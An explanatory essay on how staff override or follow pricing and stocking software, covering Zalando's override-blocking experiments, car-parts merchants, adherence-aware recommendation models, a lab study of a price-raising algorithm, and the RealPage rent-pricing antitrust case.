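In a talk called *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, Gouttes (2024), who works on pricing at Zalando, said that the pricing manager, not the tool, is responsible for reaching the financial targets. This settles who is accountable for a country's total, but not for the price of a single item, such as a jacket in Norway. An override replaces the software's price, which was based on both the jacket and the country. The category manager who looked at the jacket may not have considered Norway, and the pricing manager considered Norway without looking at the jacket.

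### Blocking the overrides

In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each group of similar products to treatment or control. Zalando blocked all overrides for the treatment products and handled overrides as usual for the control products. Keeping similar products together matters because customers might otherwise switch from a dress that had lost its discount to a near-identical one that still had it. The category managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not change their behaviour because of it.

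The first experiment, a 15-day pilot, covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the overrides that Zalando's software predicted would do worst. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effects of blocking, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

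| | First experiment, overrides predicted to do badly | Second experiment, overridden products | Second experiment, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | −0.3% |
| Sales | −65% (−69 to −62) | −39% (−46 to −33) | −5.5% (−10.6 to −0.4) |
| Revenue | −60% (−64 to −57) | −38% (−46 to −30) | −3.7% (−8.4 to +1.0) |
| Profit | +237% (+178 to +295) | −13% (−29 to +4) | −3.6% (−9.1 to +1.9) |

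The paper gives the price increases as 30% and 14%, but these are differences in logarithms, which correspond to 36% and 15%.

Huelden and colleagues conclude that blocking all overrides reduces revenue and has no significant effect on profit. The reduction in revenue is clear for the overridden products, but could be due to chance across all products. An effect on total profit would have been hard to detect. If overridden products bring in 7% of profit and blocking overrides cuts that by 13%, total profit falls by only about 0.9%, while the experiment's margin of error was more than 5 percentage points.

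The estimated 13% loss from blocking overrides depends on the method. Before the second experiment began, the overridden products in the treatment group were earning about 22% less profit than those in the control group, possibly by chance. The researchers therefore compared how profits changed in the two groups. Comparing only profits during the experiment would have put the loss at about 30%.

### What a gain of 237% means

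The overridden products had probably been losing money, which would explain how profit could more than triple while revenue fell by 60%. Huelden and colleagues measure the gain against the size of the original profit or loss, so going from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137 counts as a gain of 237%.

They mention that half of the sample made a profit with the overrides and the other half made a loss. Their figures imply that one amount was much larger than the other. If the loss was the larger, as seems likely for overrides that the software expected to do badly, Zalando gained mainly by selling fewer products at a loss.

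Part of that gain may have been temporary. Suppose Zalando bought a coat for €50 and a manager wants to clear it for €40. If the company deducts the purchase cost when it sells the coat, it records a €10 loss. Blocking the override avoids that loss during the experiment, but if the coat doesn't sell, Zalando may have to clear it for €20 at the end of the season. If the coat later sells at full price instead, the experiment understates the benefit of blocking. The published results cover only the days of the experiments, so they don't show which happened more often.

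The second experiment gives reason not to rely on the size of the gain in the first. Blocking the lower-rated half of its overrides, which corresponds to the overrides in the first experiment, raised profit by only 10.5%, and the increase was not statistically significant. The overrides in the first experiment had cut prices by about 26%, compared with 13% for the lower-rated half in the second. The deeper discounts may have done more harm, and a change in profit looks large as a percentage when the original profit or loss was small.

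### Sorting good overrides from bad

The researchers rated each override by comparing the profit margin that the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. Zalando already used a similar measure to assess pricing, but had not applied it to managers' decisions. The table shows the results of blocking overrides in the lower-rated and higher-rated halves in the second experiment.

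| | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +15% | +15% |
| Sales | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +10.5% (−9 to +30) | −32% (−54 to −11) |

Blocking overrides raised prices equally in both halves, but sales fell almost twice as much in the higher-rated half. The successful overrides were apparently on products whose customers responded strongly to a discount.

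The evidence for keeping the good overrides is stronger than the evidence for blocking the bad ones. If the overridden products earn a profit of 100 when all overrides go through, the published estimates imply that they would earn about 87 with no overrides and about 105 if Zalando blocked only the lower-rated half. The last figure could plausibly be as low as 96 or as high as 114. These products bring in 7% of total profit, so blocking the lower-rated half would raise total profit by about a third of one percent.

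### Software judging its own critics

One objection to this rating is that it relies on the same forecast the optimiser used to choose its price, so a manager's override would normally look worse than the price it replaced.

Some overrides can still score well, because a guardrail or revenue target may have stopped the optimiser from choosing the price it predicted would be most profitable. Huelden and colleagues believe this helps explain their results. But managers can also score well because they agree with the forecast, and badly because they know something it missed.

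In an invented example, a coat costs Zalando €40, including delivery and returns. The software sets a price of €80, but the manager wants €60.

| | A guardrail blocked the lower price | The coat has gone out of fashion |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales at €80 | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast sales at €60 | 250 | 150 |
| Predicted gain from the override | €1,000 | −€1,000 |
| Actual sales at €80 | 100 | 30 |
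| Actual sales at €60 | 250 | 90 |
| Actual gain from the override | €1,000 | €600 |

Both overrides make money, but a screen based on the forecast would block the second. In the first case, the manager added no information about demand, but a second opinion may still be a good reason to go beyond a guardrail.

The best answer to the objection is that the researchers judged the overrides by actual profits and the higher-rated ones did better, so the rating works to some extent on average. The lower-rated half may still include some very good overrides, possibly the ones that make the best use of a manager's knowledge of fashion.

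The forecast is also likely to be less accurate for the prices managers propose. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasting methods on about 4,500 simulated products. A standard model's average error was 11.5 when prices followed the usual policy and 16.3 when they did not. A model designed to separate the effect of price from other influences had an average error of 12.4 when prices did not follow the policy.

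According to Gouttes, Zalando never gives bestsellers deep discounts, so its data don't show what would happen if it did. The data it uses to evaluate forecasts have the same gap.

Blocking overrides would remove some of the unusual prices that could help fill this gap. According to an analysis summarized by the consultancy Charles River Associates, early overrides can improve what the algorithm learns, provided the managers' judgement is not too biased. Zalando could let through a random tenth of the low-rated overrides and measure the results, much as Microsoft could approve a few of the orders it normally rejects.

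With a permanent screen, managers might also start proposing only the overrides they had learned would get through, and Zalando would lose the independent judgement it wanted from them. It would also have to tell them which overrides it had blocked. Otherwise they would think those overrides had taken effect, just as Michelin's planners thought they had fixed the stock targets when their changes had done nothing.

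### One discount for every country

The category managers' main advantage is that they may notice a change in fashion before it appears in the sales figures. Kunz and colleagues list example inputs that include a product's brand, type, full price, past discounts, sales and stock. None of these would directly show that a style had begun to look dated. Gouttes adds that the software may lack data on events such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football championship.

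Managers can only lower prices, however, so they can use only part of what they know. A manager who expects a jacket to become popular can choose not to discount it, but she can't reverse a discount the software has already chosen.

A manager may be right that a product needs a discount in one country but still lose money by applying it in every country. For example, a 40% discount on a jacket might increase profit by €2,000 in Spain but reduce it by €3,000 in Norway, where the jacket was selling well, so the override would lose €1,000 overall. The rating applies to each product in each country, so a screen could allow the discount in Spain and block it in Norway.

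When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts varied more between countries. This confirms that managers made prices more uniform, but it doesn't show that uniformity caused most of the harm, since a 40% discount can be too deep in every country. To test whether it did, some managers would have to set discounts separately for each country, which would be a lot of extra work.

It would be less work for managers to set a range, such as 30% to 50%, and let the software choose a discount within it for each country. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a similar arrangement in which an analyst uses what she knows to set a guardrail for an algorithm. At Zalando, the range would keep the jacket's discount substantial, as the manager thinks it should be, but the discount could differ between Norway and Spain.

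### Choosing the trade-off instead of the price

No later version of the experiments with revised results seems to exist. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 working paper, which Huelden also co-wrote. The 2026 paper has newer evidence on people and software at Zalando, but it concerns sales events such as Black Friday and end-of-season sales, which take up about 35% of the year.

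For these events, staff used to combine results from the older software with their own analysis and rules of thumb, and aimed for a target average discount. The new software forecasts demand by day instead of by week and chooses the discount for each product that maximizes

long-term profit + α × revenue during the event

where revenue excludes returns and value-added tax. Gouttes explains that pricing managers choose α, a number that determines how much weight revenue gets. With a higher α, the software gives up more long-term profit for sales now.

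Suppose a 20% discount on a dress would bring €1,000 in long-term profit and €2,000 in revenue, while a 40% discount would bring €900 and €2,600. The software chooses the discount with the highest total of profit plus α times revenue. If α is 0.1, the totals are 1,200 and 1,160, so it chooses 20%. If α is 0.2, they are 1,400 and 1,420, so it chooses 40%. Changing α can change the prices of thousands of products, so the manager still doesn't examine each price. But she can compare the predicted profit, revenue and average discount at several values of α before choosing one, which is more than a pricing manager checks when approving a batch of overrides.

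Zalando compared the new system with the old one in 23 tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024. Profit was 6% higher with the new system (95% interval 0.8% to 11.0%). Revenue rose by 2.2% and sales after returns by 0.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper also highlights a 16.7% rise in profit in Germany, but this was one of the strongest results, so the average is a better guide.

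These tests do not show that Zalando gained by removing people's judgement, because the software changed at the same time. The old system used a weekly forecast and a discount target, while the new one used a daily forecast and explicitly aimed to earn profit. Birr and colleagues also kept the option to intervene manually in unforeseen events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. All of them worked at Zalando while it developed the system, as did three of the four researchers who reported the override experiments. The fourth, Werner, lists research posts at the company from 2022 to 2024 in *CV Tobias Felix Werner*.

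Managers can use α well only if the predictions next to it are realistic. In a simulation, Birr and colleagues compared two forecasting models that were about equally accurate. The first predicted 15% more profit than a benchmark based on the true demand, but its prices earned 7% less than the benchmark. The second predicted 6% less and earned 8% less. A manager using the first model would have expected far more profit than she got, and she would be responsible for missing the target.

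## Advice that staff follow only part of the time

Before Zalando blocked its managers' overrides, a US retailer of replacement car parts ran a similar test on its merchants, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The retailer's software flagged parts that sold too slowly in a particular shop to justify their shelf space, and the merchants, who choose the stock, could remove or keep them. The merchants rejected the software's advice 71.24% of the time, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022).

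*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a retailer's 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. For each part, the retailer picked about 15% of its shops at random and followed the software in those shops, even if the merchant wanted to keep the part. In the other shops, the merchant's decision stood. The retailer drew the shops separately for each part, so one shop might follow the software on brake pads and the merchant on headlamps. Differences between good and bad locations would therefore largely cancel out.

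On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. Keeping a slow-selling part can lose money even if it sells now and then. The retailer put the yearly cost of holding a part in stock at 25% of the part's cost. If a part costs $40 and sells for $80, keeping one on the shelf costs $10 a year, so it has to sell at least once every four years to cover that cost. A merchant may remember the customer who needed the part more easily than the years it went unsold.

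For parts new to the market, however, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The average effect was negative because most parts were older. This difference between new and older parts is better established than the average loss, which was significant only at the 10% level in several of the researchers' checks.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think merchants did well with new parts because the software had little sales history to learn from, while merchants could ask suppliers. Car dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty, so the manufacturers that supply them know which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand. Merchants said in interviews that they often talked to suppliers about this. A simple way to use this knowledge would be to have merchants decide on new parts and the software on old ones.

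### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

The same two researchers and Steele later ran the spare-parts trial mentioned above, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants in that trial raised profit by correcting the software's demand forecasts rather than its stocking decisions.

Merchants in the second trial overrode the software about as often as those in the first. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products. In the groups for which it gives figures, merchants changed the forecast for 72% to 82% of products. A high override rate went with a loss in one trial and a gain in the other. Perhaps merchants know more about demand than about the cost of holding stock, and changing the forecast lets them use that knowledge while the software calculates the cost. The trials also differed in other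 ways, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

The appendix also shows how a person with useful knowledge can still make a forecast worse. Each adjustment adds some error, so it helps only if it removes more than it adds. In this trial, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error and removed 4,130, for a net improvement of 1,768. They cut the average squared error by more than half for new products but hardly changed it for established ones.

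Nearly all the extra profit came from the 20% of products with the highest gross margins. Overrides reduced profit in three of the lower-margin tenths. If merchants had reviewed only the 30% of products with the highest margins, the gain would have been about 7% larger, and they would have had far fewer forecasts to read. But that cutoff was found by looking at the results, so a company would have to test it on new data.

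FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes another study of merchants' judgement about car parts, this one based on a retailer's records instead of an experiment. Managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken.

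Some of those mistakes came from pressure. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the company's own shops and 37% of the time for independent shops, whose owners suspected the software of being a sales ploy. Better forecasts would not fix that, but the retailer could offer the owners parts on consignment, so that they pay only for what they sell.

### Following advice and being persuaded by it

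Adherence can also fall after a successful trial. Zara's managers raised clearance revenue by almost 6% when they followed recommended markdowns in a pilot, according to IESE Insight. After the company extended the software to its shops worldwide, managers ignored its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven of these clearance campaigns in *Believing in Analytics* and found a pattern consistent with managers paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. Grocery managers seem to have a similar bias, perhaps because empty shelves are more visible than surplus produce. They override AI forecasts to avoid empty shelves, according to a May 2026 report covered in The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*.

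Judges appear to follow advice more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But that figure includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. The same review cites a laboratory study in which advice led people to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. Besides coming from different settings, the first figure measures agreement and the second measures influence. A company that wants to know whether its advice matters needs to measure influence, which it can do by asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice, as the metals supplier did with its salespeople.

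Researchers can also measure the influence of advice by withholding it from a random group. In a trial with nearly 6,000 Instacart shoppers, described in INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds*, shoppers given AI directions to products in the shop were 3.16% more productive than those without. This average includes any shoppers who ignored the directions. If half of those given directions ignored them and gained nothing, the gain for the other half would have been about 6.3%.

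### An algorithm that keeps prices high

Pricing advice can be good for the seller and bad for the buyer. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice from an algorithm that earns money by keeping prices high.

Three hundred participants, recruited in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, played sellers in pairs. In each round, both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices were equal. The sellers had no costs. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Each participant played five games, and the sellers were randomly re-paired between games.

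One group of 100 set prices unaided. Another 100 could choose, at the start of each game, to receive recommendations, which were already filled in but could be changed. The last 100 could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game but could not override it.

The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It opens at 4. After that, it charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous round or if both charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. A rival who undercuts it therefore gains once and then faces a low price:

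| Round | Rival's price | Algorithm's price | Rival's profit | Algorithm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

The rival earns 210 over the first two rounds by undercutting, but would have earned 240 by charging 4 both times. Two sellers who both leave their prices to the algorithm charge 4 forever, which is the most the buyers are willing to pay.

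The next table shows the average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices, calculated from the published regression estimates.

| | First game | Last game | Total paid by buyers per round, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.5 | 3.1 | 187 |
| Could delegate | 3.2 | 2.7 | 163 |
| Could get recommendations | 2.1 | 2.2 | 133 |

Unaided sellers gradually learned to keep prices up, and the algorithm seems to have hindered that learning. According to the paper's abstract, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than among unaided sellers. The group that could delegate charged less only from the second game on. In the first game it charged more than unaided sellers, and its average price across all five games did not differ significantly from theirs.

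Delegation failed because too few people chose it. On average, 53% delegated, compared with 82% who accepted recommendations when they could override them. In 44 of 127 mixed pairs, the person who kept control of their prices undercut the delegating rival, charged 1 in the next round to reset the algorithm, and then undercut the rival again. These people earned 105 a round instead of 120, but their rivals earned only about 21. Normann and colleagues suspect that the aim was to beat the other player. Sellers who had lost money this way had good reason not to delegate again.

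### How overrides prolonged the low prices

Among those who received recommendations, the trouble came from following only some of the advice. Suppose Anna and Ben both get advice from the algorithm. It recommends 4, but Anna charges 3 and takes all the buyers. The algorithm now recommends 1 to both of them. If both follow the advice, it recommends 4 again in the next round. But Anna doesn't want to sell for 1, so she enters 3 while Ben enters 1. Because the two prices are neither both 1 nor both 4, the algorithm recommends 1 again, so Anna's higher price keeps the market price low.

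When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, participants charged more 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. If each of two sellers follows that recommendation two times in three, independently of the other, both follow it in four rounds out of nine, and the low recommendation lasts 2.25 rounds on average. In the experiment it lasted 1.9 rounds on average, or 3.1 when only one of the sellers had the algorithm, and the longest spell was 21 rounds. Participants also often ignored the advice to charge 4, charging over two less on average.

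Normann and colleagues see this as a form of algorithm aversion in which people accept the algorithm in general but reject particular suggestions. An upward override could also have been an attempt to restore high prices immediately. That would have worked if both sellers had raised their prices to 4 in the same round, but they had no way to coordinate this.

Partial adherence hurt the sellers and helped the buyers, who would have paid 240 a round if all the sellers had followed the advice. But an antitrust authority would be unwise to rely on partial adherence. The participants were in a laboratory and had six prices to choose from, and a company can make advice harder to override than it was for these participants, who typed a number into a box.

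### The best plan and the best advice

If both sellers had always followed the algorithm, they would have charged 4. Without it, they would have charged about 3 by the last game. By following it only some of the time, they ended up near 2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model explains how mixing good advice with old habits can do worse than either alone. They first released it in 2022, and *Management Science* published it in January 2026.

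The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of connected decisions. At each step the system is in some state, such as a machine with moderate wear. A person chooses an action, such as repairing it or waiting. The action brings a reward and determines the chances of each possible next state. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

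Normally, software calculates the best policy and recommends it on the assumption that staff will carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add an adherence level θ, between 0 and 1:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

When θ is 0.7, staff follow the recommendation 70% of the time and otherwise do what they have always done. The software then looks for the recommendation that makes the actual policy, which is a mix of the two, earn the most.

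The advice can change when staff follow it only part of the time. For example, Plan A earns 100 if staff also follow a second instruction later and nothing if they don't, while Plan B earns 60 for certain.

| Adherence to the second instruction | Plan A earns on average | Plan B earns | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 60 | B |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | A |

Plan A is better than plan B if staff follow it, but B is the better recommendation when adherence is below 60%. The threshold stays the same if staff can also ignore the first instruction and fall back on B, because those who do so earn 60 whichever plan the software recommends.

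If B is what staff did before the software arrived, recommending A at 40% adherence leaves the company worse off than having no software. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. If skipping the second instruction wrecks the machine and costs 1,000, plan A loses 10 on average even with 90% adherence (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000). Advice calculated for the true adherence level never does worse than the usual policy, and its earnings never fall as adherence rises.

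The harm from partial adherence depends on what staff do when they ignore the advice. In a simulation of machine repair, the best advice for staff who always followed it was to repair a machine once it was halfway to breaking down. If staff otherwise never repaired machines, this advice was best only when they followed it at least 88% of the time. Below that, it could lose up to 13.3% of the possible return. If they otherwise repaired broken machines, it stayed within about 0.5% of the best possible result as long as they followed it at least 35% of the time.

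When decisions don't affect each other and staff are equally likely to accept any suggestion, the best advice is the same however often they follow it. A salesperson who rejects a suggested price charges her own, so the suggestion does no harm. If people are more likely to accept advice close to what they would have done anyway, the best advice can change. Suppose the salesperson's own price earns 100 on average. The best price earns 120, but she accepts it 30% of the time, for an average of 106. A compromise earns 112 and she accepts it 80% of the time, for an average of 109.6, so the software should suggest the compromise.

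Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a trial in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box for each order. During the trial, the software recommended a different size when it predicted more than a 50% chance that the packer would reject the original box. Packers then rejected the advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

### When the adherence level is wrong

The model treats adherence as known and, in its basic form, fixed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a company that knows only a range gets the best guarantee by planning for the lowest plausible level. In the example, a company that knows only that adherence is between 50% and 80% would recommend B. This guarantees 60 but gives up 20 if staff would have complied 80% of the time.

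The company may never notice. Once the software recommends B, nobody is told to do A, so the company gets no new data on whether people would follow that advice. Microsoft has the same problem with the orders it rejects. Recommending A occasionally, at random, would keep the estimate up to date.

Adherence also changes with experience. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model patients whose past treatment recommendations and past compliance both affect whether they comply next time. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models responses that depend on the recommendation and the situation. These refinements are sensible, but they need detailed records of how each person responded to each recommendation, and people may behave differently when they know they are being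 recorded. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) made it clear to workers that their use of AI recommendations was recorded, because employees care how they look to those who decide on promotions and layoffs.

A single adherence figure also doesn't show why people ignore instructions. If maintenance staff skip the second instruction because nobody stocks the filter it requires, software that assumes 50% adherence treats a purchasing mistake as permanent. Buying filters would raise the result from 60 to nearly 100. A company should find out why people ignore an instruction before it adjusts the advice to account for their doing so.

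### Who answers for shaded advice

Suppose the software recommends plan B instead of plan A because it is set to assume that staff won't fully follow its advice. A supervisor follows the recommendation, and the records show perfect adherence and a result of 60. She can't fairly be held responsible for the missing 40, since she never saw plan A. Whoever approved the adherence level and the decision to use it is responsible, much as whoever writes an allocation rule is responsible for the cases it assigns to software. That person should also have to review the level regularly, because the supervisor can't correct an assumption she doesn't know about.

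Shading can be unfair to reliable staff, too. Imagine 100 supervisors, of whom 50 always follow the second instruction and 50 never do. Average adherence is 50%, so the software recommends B to all of them and they earn 6,000 in total. If it instead showed them that A earns more but only works with the second step, and each chose correctly, the reliable 50 would earn 5,000 and the others 3,000, for a total of 8,000. Some of the unreliable 50 may overestimate themselves and choose A, but the total would stay above 6,000 as long as no more than 33 did.

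This is a good reason to tell staff about the shading, at least when they know better than the software whether they can complete a plan. Telling them also gives them back a decision that the shading had taken away. The main argument for secrecy is that people who know about the shading may try to undo it. If managers usually apply half of any recommended discount, the software might recommend 40% off to get 20%. Once managers find out, they may apply only a quarter, and the software would have to recommend 80%.

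But a worse problem with secrecy in this example is that a new manager who trusts the software will apply the 40%. Some experienced managers may do so too. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people can adopt an algorithm's advice under social pressure at work, even against their own judgement. Exaggerated advice is dangerous when someone follows it exactly, so a company should not use it, whether or not it discloses the exaggeration.

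How much staff need to know about the way software gives advice depends on what they can check themselves. A packer at Alibaba can see whether the goods fit in the box. A builder who relies on the model in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) would find it much harder to check the advice. In that model, software monitors workers' health and can send advice such as "take a break to drink water". When a worker's condition has declined past a threshold, the software sends the message only with a certain probability, and it adjusts both the threshold and the probability. A builder who gets no message on a hot afternoon can't tell whether he is fine or the software has held back a warning, so he needs to know that it can do this before he decides to skip his break.

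## Rent software and the question of who set the price

Property managers in the United States also follow pricing software only part of the time. RealPage, a Texas company, supplies much of this software, which recommends apartment rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company under the antitrust laws, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants.

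A property manager looking at a recommended rent is in much the same position as the metals salesperson looking at her copy's price. The case matters because it tests whether, in law, a person who accepts a suggested price has decided it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two landlords may charge the same rent if each arrived at it independently, but they may not agree on it. A court therefore has to determine whether each landlord decided independently. This is a different question from who is responsible for the rent, because a landlord can be fully answerable to a tenant for a rent it set with a competitor's help.

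### From competitors' leases to a recommended rent

The government's account of the software comes from its amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled before trial, so the details below remain allegations.

The complaint concerns two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. Landlords who used them gave RealPage data that outsiders could not see, including renewal offers, future vacancies and the rents on signed leases. Signed rents reveal more than advertised ones because landlords often give discounts.

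Every night, the software compared each building with similar ones nearby, forecast how many apartments the building would rent out, and estimated how demand would respond to a change in rent. It then recommended a price for each floor plan, such as all one-bedroom apartments of a certain size. If competitors' rents rose, it could recommend an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

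Several guardrails limited or changed these recommendations. The software calculated a minimum and a maximum from competitors' signed leases. Recommendations could exceed the maximum but could not go below the minimum. If the range was $1,500 to $2,000, the software might suggest $2,050 but never $1,450.

The floor could even lead to a higher rent when apartments were standing empty. In an invented example, a landlord wants to let ten apartments, and the software predicts these results:

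| Monthly rent | Apartments let | Total rent | Allowed by the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | 10 | $14,000 | No |
| $1,500 | 8 | $12,000 | Yes |
| $1,750 | 7 | $12,250 | Yes |

The landlord would earn most at $1,400, but the software can't recommend that rent. According to the complaint, it would instead reduce the number of apartments to let and find the rent that earned the most from them, here $1,750. RealPage called this "revenue protection" and did not let landlords turn it off. In June 2023 a landlord with many vacancies in the busy season complained that the model must be broken because it was not lowering rents much.

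The sold-out guardrail applied once a landlord had let its target number of apartments of one type, even if some were still available. An earlier version raised the recommendation to 95% of the highest rent the building had recently achieved for that floor plan. In 2022 RealPage changed this to the highest rent among competitors. If a building's highest recent rent was $1,650 and the highest competitor rent was $2,000, the recommendation would have been about $1,570 under the old rule and $2,000 under the new one. RealPage later considered changing the rule again because it caused large increases.

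### What it took to say no

Each morning, the property manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one by one and give a specific business reason each time. The reason had to involve information unavailable to the model, such as building work, rather than just a preference for another price.

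If a building has 12 floor plans and explaining each rejection takes three minutes, rejecting every suggested rent takes 36 minutes, while accepting them all takes a few seconds. RealPage asked managers to finish by 9:30 a.m.

Property managers who rejected the software's price had to explain why, usually to a pricing adviser employed by RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, for example because a manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the dispute went to her regional manager. RealPage described the advisers as part of a system of "checks and balances", but managers did not have to justify accepting a price.

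Some large landlords used their own staff instead of RealPage's advisers, but RealPage required those staff to complete its training and pass an exam. Landlords who used its advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to align their leasing agents' commissions with that goal. In at least 683 zip codes, the same adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords.

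Landlords could also switch on automatic acceptance. By default, it applied a recommendation if the rent changed by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change these limits or choose partial acceptance. With partial acceptance and a daily limit of 4%, a recommended increase of 5% was reduced to 4%, and the rest could follow the next day if the software still recommended it.

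The default limits would not have stopped a long series of increases. At 8% a week, a rent of $2,000 could reach about $2,720 in four weeks without anyone approving a change, though the software was unlikely to recommend that.

RealPage's internal guidance was to confirm that new clients had automatic acceptance switched on. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest limits of 0% to landlords who refused. The feature would then be on but would never accept a change, and the adviser would only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

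Some landlords also told competitors how they used the setting. In January 2018 a director at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competing landlord, about automatic acceptance. Greystar's director sent her the company's standard limits and the days on which automatic acceptance applied. A competitor that knows these limits can predict how closely Greystar's rents will follow the software, without seeing the rents.

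### What the acceptance rates measure

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords across the country accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Also according to the complaint, nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

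The 85% figure is weak evidence that the software influences managers' prices. If the rent is $2,000, the software recommends $2,060 and the manager leaves the rent unchanged, her price is 2.9% below the recommendation and still counts towards the 85%. If the software usually changes rents by only a few percent a day, as the default limits suggest, a manager who never followed it would often end up within 5% of its recommendation.

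Even the narrower measure can make adherence look higher than it is. If a manager cuts a recommended increase on a $2,000 rent from 2% to 1%, she charges $2,020 instead of $2,040. Her price is within 1% of the recommended rent, so RealPage would count the recommendation as accepted, although she rejected half of the increase.

But as the complaint also points out, small changes add up, and a manager who partly follows the software every day may end up charging far more than she would have without it. These rates, like those for the judges who used a risk tool, measure agreement with the software rather than its influence.

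Overrides did not always help tenants. At a RealPage meeting in May 2021, one landlord reported that the model had responded too slowly at about a third of the communities they managed, so they were charging more than the model recommended.

### Common data against freedom to refuse

The government accused landlords of two kinds of agreement with RealPage, one to share confidential data for use in pricing and the other to use the software to align their prices. A landlord could have made both agreements and still overridden the software on many days, so the government's case did not depend on landlords accepting every recommendation.

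The complaint argues that shared data and shared design each pushed rents to move together. Competing buildings received recommendations based partly on each other's leases. They also used a model with the same learned parameters, so they tended to react the same way to a change in demand. One RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

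The complaint concludes that even a landlord who rejected every recommendation would have charged rents influenced by competitors' data. After a manager set the price for a floor plan, the software adjusted it for each apartment and lease length. It might set a higher rent for a 12-month lease than for an 11-month one if too many apartments were due to become vacant in a year's time. For landlords who used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation included competitors' future vacancies.

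In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested imagining "a guy named Bob" in place of the algorithm. If Bob collected confidential leases from every landlord in a city and told each of them what to charge, being free to ignore him would not help the landlords much, because they would still have given him the leases knowing what he would do with them.

RealPage has long maintained that its customers set their own rents and are free to reject any recommendation. The acceptance rates give this claim some support, because more than half of the final prices differed from the recommendation by over 1%. Many managers evidently rejected prices even though doing so took some effort.

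RealPage denies that it broke the law or harmed tenants. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), the company's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said its use of aggregated, anonymized data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. He pointed out that the confidential rents were typically lower than advertised ones. If landlords advertise apartments at $2,100 but sign leases at $2,000, software that uses only advertised rents may recommend rents that are too high.

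That could well have happened in some buildings. But a landlord who knows what competitors really charge also has less reason to cut rents for fear that they have already cut theirs. The effect on rents depends on which of these matters more, and landlords' freedom to refuse a suggested rent does not settle that.

I find the government's argument about data more convincing than its argument about the software's buttons. The steps needed to reject a price show that RealPage wanted landlords to accept, but not that those who accepted had no choice, especially when so many landlords rejected prices.

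### The judgment of November 2025

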